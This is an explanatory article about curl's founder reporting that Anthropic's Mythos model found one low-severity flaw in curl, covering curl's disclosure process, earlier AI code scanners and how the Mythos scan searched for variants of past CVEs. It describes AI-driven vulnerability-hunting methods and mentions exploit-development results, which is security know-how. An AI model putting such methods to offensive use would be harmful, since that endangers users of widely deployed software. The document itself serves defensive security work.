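# Daniel Stenberg's report that Mythos found one minor vulnerability in curl

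## curl, Mythos and how a software flaw gets its severity

On 11 May 2026 Daniel Stenberg, the founder and lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, reported on his blog that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview (Mythos) had found one vulnerability in curl's source code. Its developer, Anthropic, had announced the model a month earlier and kept it from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Someone with access to Mythos scanned curl and sent Stenberg a report listing five vulnerabilities. His team accepted one and graded it low, the mildest of curl's four severity grades. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* Stenberg called the hype around the model so far "primarily marketing" and the alarm in April an "amazingly successful marketing stunt". He was judging one scan of one code base, and in the same post he wrote that AI code analysers in general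 find security flaws significantly better than any older kind.

### What curl does and where it runs

curl moves data between computers. A programmer types the command with a web address, and the tool fetches whatever is there, or uploads a file to it. It handles 27 transfer protocols by the count in Stenberg's slides *the state of curl* (2026), among them HTTP, on which the web runs. libcurl is the same machinery in the form of a library, which other developers build into their programs so that they need not write network code themselves.

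Most of curl's reach comes from libcurl. *Users of curl*, a chapter of the project's online book *Everything curl*, lists it in phones, cars, televisions, home routers, printers and game consoles, and in apps such as YouTube, Spotify and Instagram. Nobody knows how many copies exist, because anyone may redistribute curl without telling the project. The developers guess from licence notices, "about" boxes and requests for help. Stenberg estimated "over twenty billion" installations in a post on 11 May and "perhaps thirty billion" two weeks later in *The pressure* (2026). The higher figure is a revised estimate and doesn't reflect growth in the number of devices.

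curl has about 176,000 lines of C code, not counting blank lines. That is 660,000 words, 12% more than the English *War and Peace*. Much of this code reads data from servers that the user does not control. If libcurl mishandles a reply, connecting to a hostile server may be enough to harm a device. Every product that includes that version of libcurl has the same weakness until its maker ships an update.

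### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic made two claims about Mythos, one about finding vulnerabilities and one about exploiting them, or turning a weakness into a working attack. The press and public tended to treat these as a single claim. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), encouraged this by stating that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at both.

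Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Outsiders could check little of this in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld their details. The company's technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, offered a partial check. Hired security experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. According to the post, the OpenBSD flaw came out of about a thousand runs, which together cost just under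 $20,000.

The evidence on exploiting was more striking. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of vulnerabilities in Firefox but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos, it produced 181 working exploits. In May the same team wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that this had concerned them most in testing and was a main reason for the restricted release. A scan that returns a list of flaws in source code, like the one Stenberg received, bears on the claim that Mythos can find flaws but doesn't test the claim that it can exploit them.

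Anthropic restricted the release through Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix their flaws before models of similar ability became common. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Open-source projects got access through Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, whose representatives approached Stenberg. By 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

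### Bugs, vulnerabilities and the tools that look for them

A bug is any error in a program. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to harm users, and the curl team calls any other bug "just a bug". A false positive is a reported problem that turns out not to be one, for instance because the program's documentation warns about the behaviour. Once a project or another authority accepts a vulnerability, the flaw normally gets a CVE, a public identifier that everyone can use to refer to it.

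Experts can disagree about whether a bug counts as a vulnerability, and the same expert can change their mind. One Friday in April 2026, Stenberg confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then decided that afternoon that it was just a bug, he wrote in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*.

Many of the worst vulnerabilities in C programs are memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Suppose a download tool contains these invented lines:

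```c
/* the caller rejects names over 15 characters */
char name[16];
strcpy(name, name_from_server);
```

The second line sets aside 16 bytes for a file name, and the third copies in the name the server sent. C does not check that the name fits, so a 40-character name causes a buffer overflow, in which the extra characters overwrite whatever is next in memory. If that includes the location of the code to run next, the server's operator may be able to take over the program. In a use-after-free, the program releases a piece of memory but keeps its address. New data, perhaps from an attacker, then fills the space, and the program goes on treating it as the old contents. The curl project labels such vulnerabilities "C mistakes", meaning that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented them.

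One way to look for the error in those three lines is fuzzing, which means running the program on huge numbers of malformed or random inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer that tried long names would soon trigger this error, and the crash would prove it exists. But fuzzing finds only the errors its inputs trigger, and watching for crashes misses flaws that don't cause one, such as a login function that accepts an empty password.

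Conventional static analysis applies fixed rules to the code without running it. A rule against `strcpy` would flag the third line even if the comment were true and the caller did reject long names, which is how such tools produce false positives.

A language model can read the comment as a statement about the code, look at the caller and report that the check it describes is missing. Stenberg listed this ability first among the ways AI analysers differ from older ones. AI analysers can also compare curl with a protocol's published specification, spot wrong assumptions about other people's libraries, and examine code for platforms on which the project cannot run its usual analysers. They explain what they find and often supply a patch, though it is usually incomplete.

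Bug hunting can combine reading code with running it, as Anthropic's own searches did. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos a program, its source code and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, picked out a possible flaw, ran the program to test for it, and wrote a report if the test confirmed it. Each copy of the model started from a different file, and another copy then judged whether each reported bug was real and worth attention. A standard tool can confirm memory errors with almost perfect accuracy. The team had no such check for logic errors, so someone who knows what the program is supposed to do has to decide whether those are real.

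### From report to published advisory

A security team of seven experienced maintainers makes that decision at curl. In May 2026, outside researchers reported suspected vulnerabilities through HackerOne, a website for confidential vulnerability reports. The project had stopped paying rewards at the end of January and tried taking reports through GitHub, which hosts its code, but returned to HackerOne on 1 March. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg complained, among other things, that GitHub gave the team no way to publish rejected reports.

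*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the security team handles a new report, which only the team and the reporter can see. Several members examine the claim, which takes hours to days, and they dismiss most reports. Some describe real bugs that aren't security problems, and those move to the public bug tracker. For the small fraction that remains, the team and the reporter work out exactly what triggers the flaw and what it can lead to, agree on a severity, and write a first patch.

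How the curl team fixes a flaw depends on its severity. Under its May 2026 procedure, the team fixed low and medium flaws in the public code straight away, without disclosing that they were security flaws. Since 26 October 2026, it has handled reports of such flaws publicly from the start. The team keeps a fix for a high or critical flaw private until about 48 hours before the release, to give attackers as little time as possible to study it.

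Meanwhile the team reserves a CVE number and writes an advisory that describes the mistake, its possible consequences, the affected versions and the exact changes that introduced and removed the mistake. About a week before the release, the team warns the makers of open-source operating systems. On release day it publishes everything, including the original report and the discussion. Rejected reports become public too. Releases normally come every eight weeks, so a confirmed flaw may stay secret for most of two months. That is why Stenberg's post of 11 May gave the severity of the Mythos finding but did not describe the flaw.

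curl's disclosure policy also lists what the team does not regard as a vulnerability. Small memory leaks are out, and so are transfers that never end, faults in experimental features that are off by default, and trouble that arises only when a programmer uses libcurl in a way its documentation does not support. A hostile server that can crash curl, and do nothing worse, has usually found just a bug. Compare the OpenBSD flaw in Anthropic's announcement, which also let a remote attacker cause a crash and which Anthropic presented as a major find. There is a reason for the difference, since a crashed operating system takes the whole machine down, whereas the curl team expects applications to cope with a crash in curl. Still, it makes a count of vulnerabilities in curl hard to compare with a count from another project.

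### Severity grades and who assigns them

A low-severity vulnerability in curl is very hard to exploit or unlikely to be exploited, for example because it depends on precise timing or on a rare platform or option. Medium-severity flaws are easier to trigger or involve more widely used features, but something else usually has to go wrong before they become serious. A high-severity flaw is serious by itself and not hard to exploit. The curl team reserves "critical" for flaws that let a remote attacker run code on a common setup without logging in or needing any action by the user.

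curl rarely grades a vulnerability above medium. Stenberg counted two such grades among about eighty confirmed vulnerabilities in the roughly five years to September 2025. curl's list of its most serious flaws has no entry between October 2023 and October 2026, and the project has only ever graded two vulnerabilities critical, one published in 2000 and the other in 2013. A genuine vulnerability in curl is therefore nearly always graded low or medium, whoever finds it, so the grade of a single finding is weak evidence of how good the tool was.

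Much of the industry uses a different scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), in which an online calculator turns a few answers into a number from 0 to 10. The curl project refuses to use it. In *CVSS is dead to us*, Stenberg argued that the calculator has no field for how few users a flaw affects, and that nobody can give one number to a flaw in a library that runs in billions of different settings. His example was CVE-2024-11053, which curl had graded low. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which fills in missing scores, gave it 9.1, or critical. Stenberg asked the agency to lower the score at least to 5.3, the result he had got from the calculator, and within ninety minutes it had changed the score to 3.4. Defenders of CVSS replied under the post that the number is only a starting point, which each organisation should adjust to its own systems. That may be what the designers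 intended, but Stenberg was complaining about security scanners that raise alarms based on the unadjusted published score.

curl does control its CVE numbers. This goes back to an episode in August 2023, when someone registered CVE-2020-19909 for a bug that the curl team had judged harmless, and fixed, four years earlier. The project's page on the affair, *Bogus report filed by anonymous*, advises users to relax. In January 2024 curl became a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation with the right to issue CVEs for its own products, and Stenberg (2024), in *curl is a CNA*, hoped that this would make it harder to file "stupid curl CVEs".

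It also means that the people who maintain the code decide whether a flaw in it counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg openly acknowledges that they have some reason to keep the number down. Every CVE creates work for security teams around the world, he wrote in *a CVE dispute*, so the team issues none for flaws it considers "lower than LOW", where harm is conceivable but would take a chain of very unlikely conditions. The team publishes its rejected reports, so outsiders can check these decisions. A reporter who disagrees can appeal to MITRE, the organisation that oversees the CVE system. The first appeal against curl, in February 2026, concerned an error in how curl compared a website's name with its security certificate. The error mattered only for names beginning with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. MITRE asked the curl team for its reasons three times and on 24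 June agreed that the bug deserved no CVE.

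## AI tools that had searched curl before Mythos, August 2025 to April 2026

Several AI tools had searched curl's code in the nine months before May 2026, and conventional tools had been searching it for much longer. Mythos could find only the flaws that these earlier searches had left behind, so the number it found that May means little without an account of those searches.

### What conventional tools had covered

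The curl team began running good static analysers around 2011, had its first security audit in 2016 and started fuzzing in 2017. Partly because of the audit, the team fixed 24 vulnerabilities in 2016, more than in any previous year. In *more views on curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg counted the flaws now known to have been in each old release, and found that high-severity ones became rarer from about 2017 and had nearly vanished by 2019. Fuzzing was the only cause he could think of. He also warned that half of all curl's vulnerabilities take six years or more to be found, so the counts for recent releases will rise.

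By October 2025 the project was using five static analysers, the fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz and compilers set to their strictest warnings, and it fixed everything they flagged. *A new breed of analyzers* (Stenberg, 2025) explains that this setup left some code unchecked, because a conventional analyser needs a working build and each build of curl contains only part of the code. Curl runs on more than 100 operating systems and can be combined with many different optional libraries, so there are far too many possible builds to check them all. AI analysers read the source files directly, including the parts that no test machine compiles. Stenberg thought this was a main reason why they found so much.

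### ZeroPath's 600 potential issues

The first accurate AI-assisted vulnerability report came from Google's Big Sleep team on 11 August 2025 and became CVE-2025-9086. That month, curl was also one of the programs in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The organisers planted flaws in the code, and the teams' AI systems had to find and patch them without human help. In *AIxCC curl details*, Stenberg called the planted flaws "rather straight forward". By December the curl team had reviewed the contest's results and found no real problem in curl. The contestants were looking for planted flaws, though, so this isn't much evidence that the code was free of real ones.

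In mid-September 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers reported a buffer overflow in curl's code for Kerberos logins over FTP. The report was correct, but other errors had broken the feature so thoroughly that nobody could reach the flaw. The team issued no CVE and deleted the feature. Rogers then sent a list of more than 200 potential issues, followed by lists of 47 and 158. By 22 October, Stenberg put the total at over 600. Rogers had been trying out several commercial scanners, without payment from their makers. He wrote in *Retrospective* that one of them, ZeroPath, had found about 98% of the bugs that curl fixed.

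ZeroPath's makers have published an outline of how it works, and Rogers, in *Hacking with AI SASTs*, inferred some of the rest from its output. The tool first parses the code into a syntax tree, a map of the program's structure that other software can query. It also tries to work out what the program is for, because the same behaviour can be a flaw in one program and the purpose of another. A language model cannot usefully search a few hundred thousand lines for flaws at once, so the tool finds places to start by running conventional rules, set so loosely that they flag far too much, and by asking the model about one function or file at a time. The model investigates each possible flaw by reading related functions and tracing where the data comes from. A last pass removes duplicates and false positives and assigns a severity.

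Rogers found that ZeroPath often misread C macros, which are abbreviations that the compiler expands, and that it reported the same issue more than once. He also noticed that AI scanners returned different bugs each time he ran them, so a single scan may find only some of the bugs a tool can detect.

Several of the curl findings depended on knowing a protocol's rules. In TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol, the client must stay with the server port that answered first. curl didn't check this, so an attacker on the same network could have inserted their own data. The mail protocols SMTP and IMAP require programs to ignore case in certain keywords. curl recognised only one form, so its connection to a server that used the other might have been unencrypted. The findings also included dozens of memory leaks, one of which had been in the code for over a decade.

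The team made about 50 fixes from the first list, roughly a quarter of the entries. *How ZeroPath's AI Code Scanner Won Over the curl Project* (ZeroPath, 2025) reports nearly 170 fixed issues by 21 October. Rogers had submitted 20 of the changes himself, and the maintainers had written about 130 patches from the raw output. According to Rogers, Stenberg put false positives at around 20%. Many of the other unfixed entries were accurate but too minor to fix, or were not faults in the team's view.

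ZeroPath's account mentions no CVE among the 170. The quality of the findings impressed Stenberg, but he called the new tools an evolution, not a revolution, pointing out that curl fixes several hundred bugs in a normal release anyway.

### AISLE and Codex Security

The security company AISLE began at almost the same time with much shorter lists. On 23 September 2025 its co-founder Stanislav Fort reported a flaw that the curl team confirmed as a vulnerability, and he soon sent two lists totaling around twenty possible issues. By the end of January 2026, when curl closed its bug bounty, AISLE had 29 valid findings by its own count: 24 code changes and five CVEs. One CVE was for a way to bypass key pinning, an option to accept only a server with a particular cryptographic key. AISLE has a product to sell, but anyone can check the CVEs in curl's advisories, which credit whoever reported each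 flaw.

AISLE's 29 findings are not comparable with ZeroPath's 600, because the 29 exclude any that the curl team rejected. They still suggest, when compared with ZeroPath's 170 fixes, that AISLE was the more useful tool for finding vulnerabilities, as opposed to bugs in general.

Little is public about AISLE's method. *AISLE Discovered 5 CVEs in curl* describes a system of several AI agents that works in phases and doesn't depend on any single leading model. The company has reported finding previously unknown flaws in the FreeBSD operating system with small, cheap models. If that is right, the software around a model can matter as much as the model, which complicates any comparison with Mythos. The curl team itself has used AISLE's tool since early February 2026, and AISLE found many more flaws after the Mythos scan.

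OpenAI's Codex Security, formerly called Aardvark, is the best documented of the three tools but has the fewest reported findings in curl. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, it starts by writing a threat model, which describes what the system does, what it trusts and where it is exposed, and which the user can correct. The tool then uses the threat model to search for vulnerabilities, tries to reproduce them in an isolated copy of the system, and proposes patches. The announcement lists flaws in OpenSSH, GnuTLS, Chromium and other projects, but does not mention curl. In March 2026, Stenberg named Codex Security as one of the three AI analysers that had searched curl's code, but did not say what it had found.

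Stenberg gave only a combined total for AISLE, ZeroPath and Codex Security. In his post about the Mythos result, he credited them with 200 to 300 merged bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months and "probably a dozen or more" CVEs. If ZeroPath's count is right, more than half of those fixes were in place by late October 2025.

The number of bug fixes per release is consistent with an early peak in findings. Two successive releases had about 400 each, which Stenberg attributed mainly to the AI analysers, and the next, on 11 March 2026, had 264. Two days later he wrote in his weekly email, *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, that the three tools seemed to have reported most of what they could find in the existing code. He had seen the same thing with static analysers and again with fuzzing, when each new kind of tool produced a large number of findings, the team worked through them, and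 things returned to normal.

### AI review of proposed changes

Those scans covered code already in curl, but the project also began using AI to review proposed changes. Developers submit each change as a pull request, which others examine before a maintainer merges it. An AI reviewer comments on the pull request, and the author can dismiss the comments or fix the problems before the code is merged, which leaves fewer bugs for later scans to find.

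In October 2025 Stenberg tried GitHub's Copilot for reviewing pull requests and found it "mostly underwhelming". By December he was asking both Copilot and a rival, Augment Code, to review his own pull requests. He reported in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* that they rarely made the same comments, so two reviewers were better than one. He paid for neither, and said he would otherwise have had to weigh the cost.

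Stenberg doesn't think the AI reviewers are good enough to replace people, who catch other things and keep changes in line with the program's design. But he wrote in *A human in control* (2026) that on a complicated change, the bots commonly find another issue or two after the humans have no more objections, and that more often than not the remark is worth acting on. There is no count of the bugs stopped this way. The team still merges some bugs, and fixing old ones creates a few more.

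### From invented reports to "high quality chaos"

Alongside the good findings from ZeroPath and AISLE, curl was receiving worthless reports from strangers. In May 2025 Stenberg announced an instant ban for anyone who submitted "AI slop", meaning unchecked chatbot text. He wrote that the project had not yet seen one valid security report made with AI help (quoted in Willison, 2025). Typical slop described vulnerabilities in functions that did not exist, or objected to any use of `strcpy`. By July, about 20% of the year's submissions were slop and only 5% had proved to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report took up three or four members of the security team for half an hour to three hours.

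For some months the curl team received a mix of good and bad reports. In one week of December 2025 it received six, of which two were plainly slop and one was a real vulnerability. That vulnerability was the third waiting for the next release, and AI tools had found all three.

In March 2026 the balance shifted from slop to useful reports. In *High-Quality Chaos*, a post of 22 April, Stenberg declared the slop problem over. Reports were coming in at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them showed signs of AI help, and 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, as good a rate as before AI. Many others described non-security bugs or unclear documentation. In the first half of 2025 the project had received about two reports a week, which at a 5% confirmation rate comes to one genuine vulnerability every ten weeks. By mid-April 2026 a report arrived every 20 hours on average, which at 15–16%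 comes to more than one genuine vulnerability a week.

When a reader asked what curl had done to bring this about, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". That isn't quite true, because curl had stopped paying for reports, which may well have driven off some of the people who sent slop. But that can't explain why so many more good reports came in, and developers from more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same thing. Better tools are the likelier cause of the increase in good reports. Nobody can say which tools, since reporters rarely name the model they used.

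### Release 8.20.0 and what was left to find

The number of confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting a fix rose during April, although Stenberg had said in March that the analysers had found most of what they could. On 4 April 2026 two were waiting for the next release. A week later there were three, and a week after that six. Curl 8.20.0, released on 29 April, fixed eight, the most in one release since the 2016 audit, as Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] May 8, 2026*. That brought the total since 1998 to 188. The release also contained 282 bug fixes, slightly more than the one before.

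Judging by their titles, all eight were logic errors rather than memory-safety flaws. Four involved reusing connections. After a transfer, curl keeps the connection open so that the next transfer to the same place can start faster. Before reusing it, curl has to check that the new transfer has the same login and security requirements. In CVE-2026-4873, it failed to check whether the new transfer required encryption. Others leaked passwords or cookies to the wrong server. Fuzzers and fixed-rule analysers are poorly suited to finding such mistakes.

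The day after the release, in *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg suggested using the age of newly found vulnerabilities to judge how close the tools were to finding everything. If they were close, the vulnerabilities they still found should be young, because the old ones would be gone. In curl, the average age was steady at about eight years and the median at seven, and one flaw fixed in March had been in the code for almost 25 years. The number of bug fixes had not started to fall either. Stenberg concluded, "We are not close", but admitted that one project's figures are weak evidence.

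Curl still had plenty of bugs, but they had become harder to find. AISLE's researchers wrote in June that "the easy bugs are long gone" and that the remaining ones were in old protocol code, the reuse of connections and other state, and the choice of credentials. Stenberg had written in *[Daniel's week] April 24, 2026* that every new AI analyser so far had found dozens to hundreds of issues in curl, few of them vulnerabilities, and he expected a long list from Mythos too. ZeroPath had produced its 600 findings from code that no such tool had systematically searched before. Mythos would search the same code after some 200 to 300 AI-prompted fixes, so even a better tool could be expected to return a shorter list. An empty list would have been harder to excuse, because other tools had just found eight vulnerabilities for a single release.

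## How Mythos scanned curl on 6 May 2026

Stenberg expected to run Mythos on curl himself. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, Linux Foundation chief executive Jim Zemlin promised in *Introducing Project Glasswing* (2026) that open-source maintainers would get free access. The foundation's Alpha-Omega project handled the access. It pays for security work on widely used open-source software and lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among its backers.

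Stenberg accepted Alpha-Omega's offer and signed a contract, then waited weeks without getting access. On 24 April he wrote in his weekly email that problems unknown to him were holding it up, and that as far as he could tell nobody else had tried the model on curl either. On 8 May he described the roll-out as stalled. Meanwhile, someone who already had access had offered to scan curl for him and send a report. He happily accepted, and that person ran the scan on 6 May. In his post of 11 May, Stenberg explained that it mattered little to him who ran the model, because he would not have had much time to experiment with prompts anyway.

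Stenberg has deliberately not named that person. When a reader on Mastodon asked whether Anthropic had known, he replied "no idea, probably not", though his post thanks Anthropic and Alpha-Omega for providing the model and tools and doing the scan. The Apache Software Foundation got its first results in a similar way, when people from Alpha-Omega ran Mythos on two of its projects. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes the findings as specific and well reasoned.

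On 11 May Stenberg published only extracts from the report. He linked to the full text on 2 July, eight days after curl 8.21.0 had fixed the one confirmed vulnerability. The full text is on GitHub under his user name as *curl security review log* (bagder, 2026). It has 35 findings by his count, most of them minor bugs and remarks on code quality. He wrote in *[Daniel's week] July 3, 2026* that he could not share the prompts or describe the process because he had not run the scan.

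The log also leaves out the prompts, the cost, the running time and the name of any model. It dates a single working session, on 6 May. AI scanners can return different bugs on each run, but the log shows no sign of repeated runs like the thousand or so Anthropic made to find the OpenBSD flaw.

### Where Mythos planned to look

Mythos scanned commit 455bebc2c7 of curl's main branch. The scan covered 178,000 lines of C in two directories, `lib/` for libcurl and `src/` for the command-line tool.

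The log begins by predicting that Mythos was unlikely to find anything in the code that most transfers pass through (HTTP/1, the core of the URL parser, and TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS), because fuzzers, static analysers and paid auditors had checked curl so often. The plan was therefore to concentrate on places that earlier searches had probably neglected. The first targets were code changed in the previous 90 days, which fuzzers had not had long to test, and then protocols that hardly anyone uses or audits, such as DICT, Gopher and Telnet. The plan also included the clean-up code that runs after an error, arithmetic on lengths that an attacker can choose, the command-line tool, the build system, code for particular platforms such as Windows, and interactions between curl's features.

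This plan was sensible for code with curl's history, but Mythos did not give every item the same attention. Developers had made 1,837 changes to curl in the previous six months, but the entry for recent changes describes an in-depth review of only one new file, `peer.c`, which was a day old. Mythos read other recently rewritten code, including the code for SOCKS proxies, under other headings.

### How Mythos checked its suspicions

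Mythos first went through the code file by file, looking for memory-safety flaws. A main session handed out files to sub-agents, which are separate sessions of a language model. They read the files in parallel and reported anything suspicious. The main session then rechecked each suspicion against the source code before recording it as a finding. According to the log, the review was "hand-driven", which suggests that a person directed it, but there is no record of what that person told the model to do.

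A suspicion had to pass five tests to count as a finding. Take the invented download tool from earlier, which copies a file name from the server into 16 bytes of memory. Mythos would have had to

1. trace the name back to the server, to be sure that an attacker could choose it,
2. check every function on the way for one that already rejects long names,
3. make sure that the type of the variable doesn't rule out the dangerous value,
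4. confirm that a normal build of the program includes this code and can reach it, and
5. state the damage exactly, for example that a 40-character name writes 25 bytes past the end of a 16-byte buffer.

Mythos kept a separate list of suspected flaws that failed a test, with the reason for each. One was that a function in `peer.c` could return early and skip its clean-up. That could happen only if a port number contained a non-digit character, but an earlier step had already ruled this out.

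Mythos also noted the files in which it had found nothing, so that a restarted session would not repeat the work. A typical entry covers the file-transfer protocol TFTP, where the curl team had disclosed a buffer overflow in 2019 involving the size of the data blocks that client and server agree on. Mythos checked that the fix was still in place. The server can't raise the block size above what curl asked for, and curl reserves enough memory for that size.

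Stenberg guessed in May that the scan had applied a high threshold for certainty, and the five tests support his guess. Requiring a normal build may have excluded some findings, since earlier AI tools had done well on curl partly by reading code that no test machine compiles. Mythos held back one suspected problem with connection reuse partly because triggering it required an uncommon build.

The scan also applied curl's own rules about what counts as a vulnerability. Mythos had read the project's disclosure policy, used its severity scale, and listed bugs that the policy excludes, such as small memory leaks, separately from the claimed vulnerabilities. The curl log refers only to the project's public documents, not to any special briefing from the maintainers. Before the Apache Software Foundation scanned 230 of its repositories with a newer version, Mythos 5, in August 2026, volunteers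 from each participating project described which parts of their software matter most and which inputs it trusts. Scans that started from such a description cost about a fifth less.

### Searching for variants of old flaws

After the file-by-file reading, Mythos examined curl's past vulnerabilities. The project publishes details of all its CVEs on its website and in a machine-readable data file. Mythos sorted the file's 188 entries into classes, then searched the whole code base for similar mistakes that might have gone unnoticed.

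| Kind of past flaw | CVEs (approx.) | Where Mythos looked for more |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing outside a buffer | 35 | Already covered in the file-by-file reading |
| Reusing a connection that doesn't fit the new transfer | 22 | Every option that affects whether two transfers may share a connection |
| Certificate check missing with one of the encryption libraries curl can use | 22 | Every security feature with every library |
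| Login details sent to the wrong place after a redirect | 15 | Every type of login with every type of redirect |
| Use-after-free, or releasing the same memory twice | 12 | Clean-up after errors, and data that several parts of the program share |
| Host names compared wrongly, for cookies or for the rule that a site needs HTTPS | 10 | Trailing dots, capitals, and other ways to write the same name |
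| Mistakes with `.netrc`, a file of stored passwords | 5 | The places that use the file, since Mythos had already read the code that parses it |
| Interference with the switch to encryption | 3 | Every protocol that can switch during a connection |

The counts add up to about 124, so roughly a third of the 188 flaws fell outside the eight classes.

CVE-2021-22947, from the last row, shows how such a search works. A mail or FTP connection can start unencrypted and switch to TLS once the client asks and the server agrees. Before the 2021 fix, an attacker on the network could attach extra replies to the server's unencrypted answer. curl kept these replies in memory, switched to TLS, and trusted them as if they had come over the encrypted connection. curl now aborts the connection if any reply is still unread when it switches.

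The same mistake was possible in any protocol with such a switch, so Mythos examined all of them. It found the check in the code for FTP and the mail protocols IMAP, POP3 and SMTP. The code for LDAP, a protocol for looking things up in directories, doesn't have the check or need it, because an outside library matches each reply to a numbered request, so a stray reply can't be held over and read later. Mythos marked this whole class of mistake as clean.

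Mythos claimed five vulnerabilities, none of which came from reading 64,000 lines of code one by one. Three came from the search for variants, and two came from a last phase in which it tried nine further approaches. Three of the nine extended methods that had worked in the search for variants, and the others included comparing curl's documentation with its code. Mythos found one of the last phase's two vulnerabilities by listing every user setting that the network code reads and checking whether curl compares that setting before it reuses a connection. It found the other by checking whether programs that share data between threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) always lock the data before changing it.

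### What Mythos ran

According to the log, the scan involved running code as well as reading it, mainly to confirm suspicions. Mythos, or the person directing it, compiled the snapshot with sanitizers, which are compiler options that stop a program when it makes a memory error or an invalid calculation. This reproduced two ordinary bugs in the command-line tool, including a crash caused by an extremely long configuration file (150,000 lines in the test).

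Another test used an SSH server, which handles encrypted logins and file transfers, set up to accept one user's key and refuse another's. A small program checked whether curl would let the second user reuse the first user's connection. A second program used libcurl's certificate options in a build with wolfSSL, one of the TLS libraries that curl supports. These two experiments confirmed the behaviour behind two of the five claimed vulnerabilities, and the other three claims were based only on reading the code.

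In one case, Mythos searched for flaws by running code. It generated seven test certificates, most of them odd in some way, such as one valid for any host name. It then tried each certificate on a local server, connecting with five builds of curl that each used a different TLS library. Two of the libraries accepted certificates that the others refused. Someone reading curl's own code could easily miss such differences, because the TLS library checks the certificates.

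Mythos measured which functions ran during some simple curl commands, then looked through the files in which none had run. It did this instead of a full fuzzing run, which would have needed a build of several hours. Only 28% of functions ran, and curl had no replies to process because the commands went to ports where no server was listening. Mythos found one file this way that it had not yet read, but found no vulnerability in it. Skipping the fuzzing probably made little difference, as OSS-Fuzz tests curl continuously.

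### Coverage and the "no memory-safety" statement

The log lists many areas that the scan covered, including the minor protocols, three generations of HTTP, FTP, the login methods, the code that checks certificates with each TLS library, connection reuse, the command-line tool, platform-specific code, and the build system. The list includes HTTP/1 and TLS, where Mythos had predicted it would find nothing. It has no separate entry for the URL parser, for which Mythos had made the same prediction.

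Mythos read about 55 files line by line, or about 64,000 of the 178,000 lines (36%). According to the log, the `.c` files alone have about 123,000 lines, and 64,000 is about half of that. Mythos searched the rest of the code for particular patterns, such as calculations that decide how much memory to reserve, so it may have covered a subject without reading all its code.

Stenberg singled out the sentence "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found" and quoted it on its own. In the log, it is part of the summary of the first phase, the file-by-file reading, and applies only to that phase. It would contradict one of the five claimed vulnerabilities if it applied to the whole scan. Mythos described a missing lock that could lead two threads to release the same memory, which is a memory-safety flaw, yet the log introduces all five as logic bugs without memory corruption.

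Even for the first phase, the sentence describes what a search found and does not prove that the code was free of such flaws. curl's list of vulnerabilities in version 8.20.0, released a week before the scan, now includes two use-after-free errors and a double-free (releasing the same memory twice).

### curl's protections against memory errors

According to the log, the clean result was due to defences that the curl team had built into the code. Those defences were partly responsible. *Writing C for curl* (Stenberg, 2025) estimates that about 40% of curl's vulnerabilities came directly from using C, compared with the 60–70% that people often quote from a few large companies and projects. Stenberg could not tell whether curl really had fewer such mistakes or its team just counted them differently.

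Capped buffers are the most widespread of these defences. A dynamic buffer, or dynbuf, is a stretch of memory that grows as a program adds data to it. curl's *dynbuf* documentation requires the programmer to set a maximum size for each one, and trying to exceed it returns an error. This blocks buffer overflows. If the invented download tool had used a dynbuf instead of 16 fixed bytes, it would have made room for the 40-character name, or refused the name if it exceeded the maximum. The maximum depends on the buffer's purpose. It is 4,096 bytes for a word in a `.netrc` file, for example, and 10 megabytes for a line in a configuration file. When Stenberg introduced dynbufs in 2020, he told curl's mailing list that several past security problems had come from resizing memory and from "ridiculous string lengths".

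Numbers that arrive as text pose another danger. If a server sends a number too large for the variable that stores it, the value can wrap round and become small or negative. A program that uses it as a length may then reserve too little memory and write past the end. C's standard function `atoi` doesn't check for this, and returns 0 when the text isn't a number. curl's replacement, `curlx_str_number`, takes a maximum from the programmer and returns an error for anything above it. It also rejects leading spaces and plus or minus signs, as Stenberg explains in *Parsing integers in C*. When an FTP server sends the six numbers that tell curl where to connect for a download, curl rejects any above 255. The team removed the last calls to `atoi` in November 2025.

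Copying text can cause a similar overflow. C marks the end of a text with a zero byte, so a copy needs one byte more than the length of the text. On a 32-bit machine the largest possible length is 4,294,967,295, and adding one gives 0. A program that didn't check for this would reserve no memory and then start copying four gigabytes into it. The function `curlx_memdup0` rejects such a length. It also reserves the memory and makes the copy in a single step, so a programmer can't accidentally use different sizes for the two.

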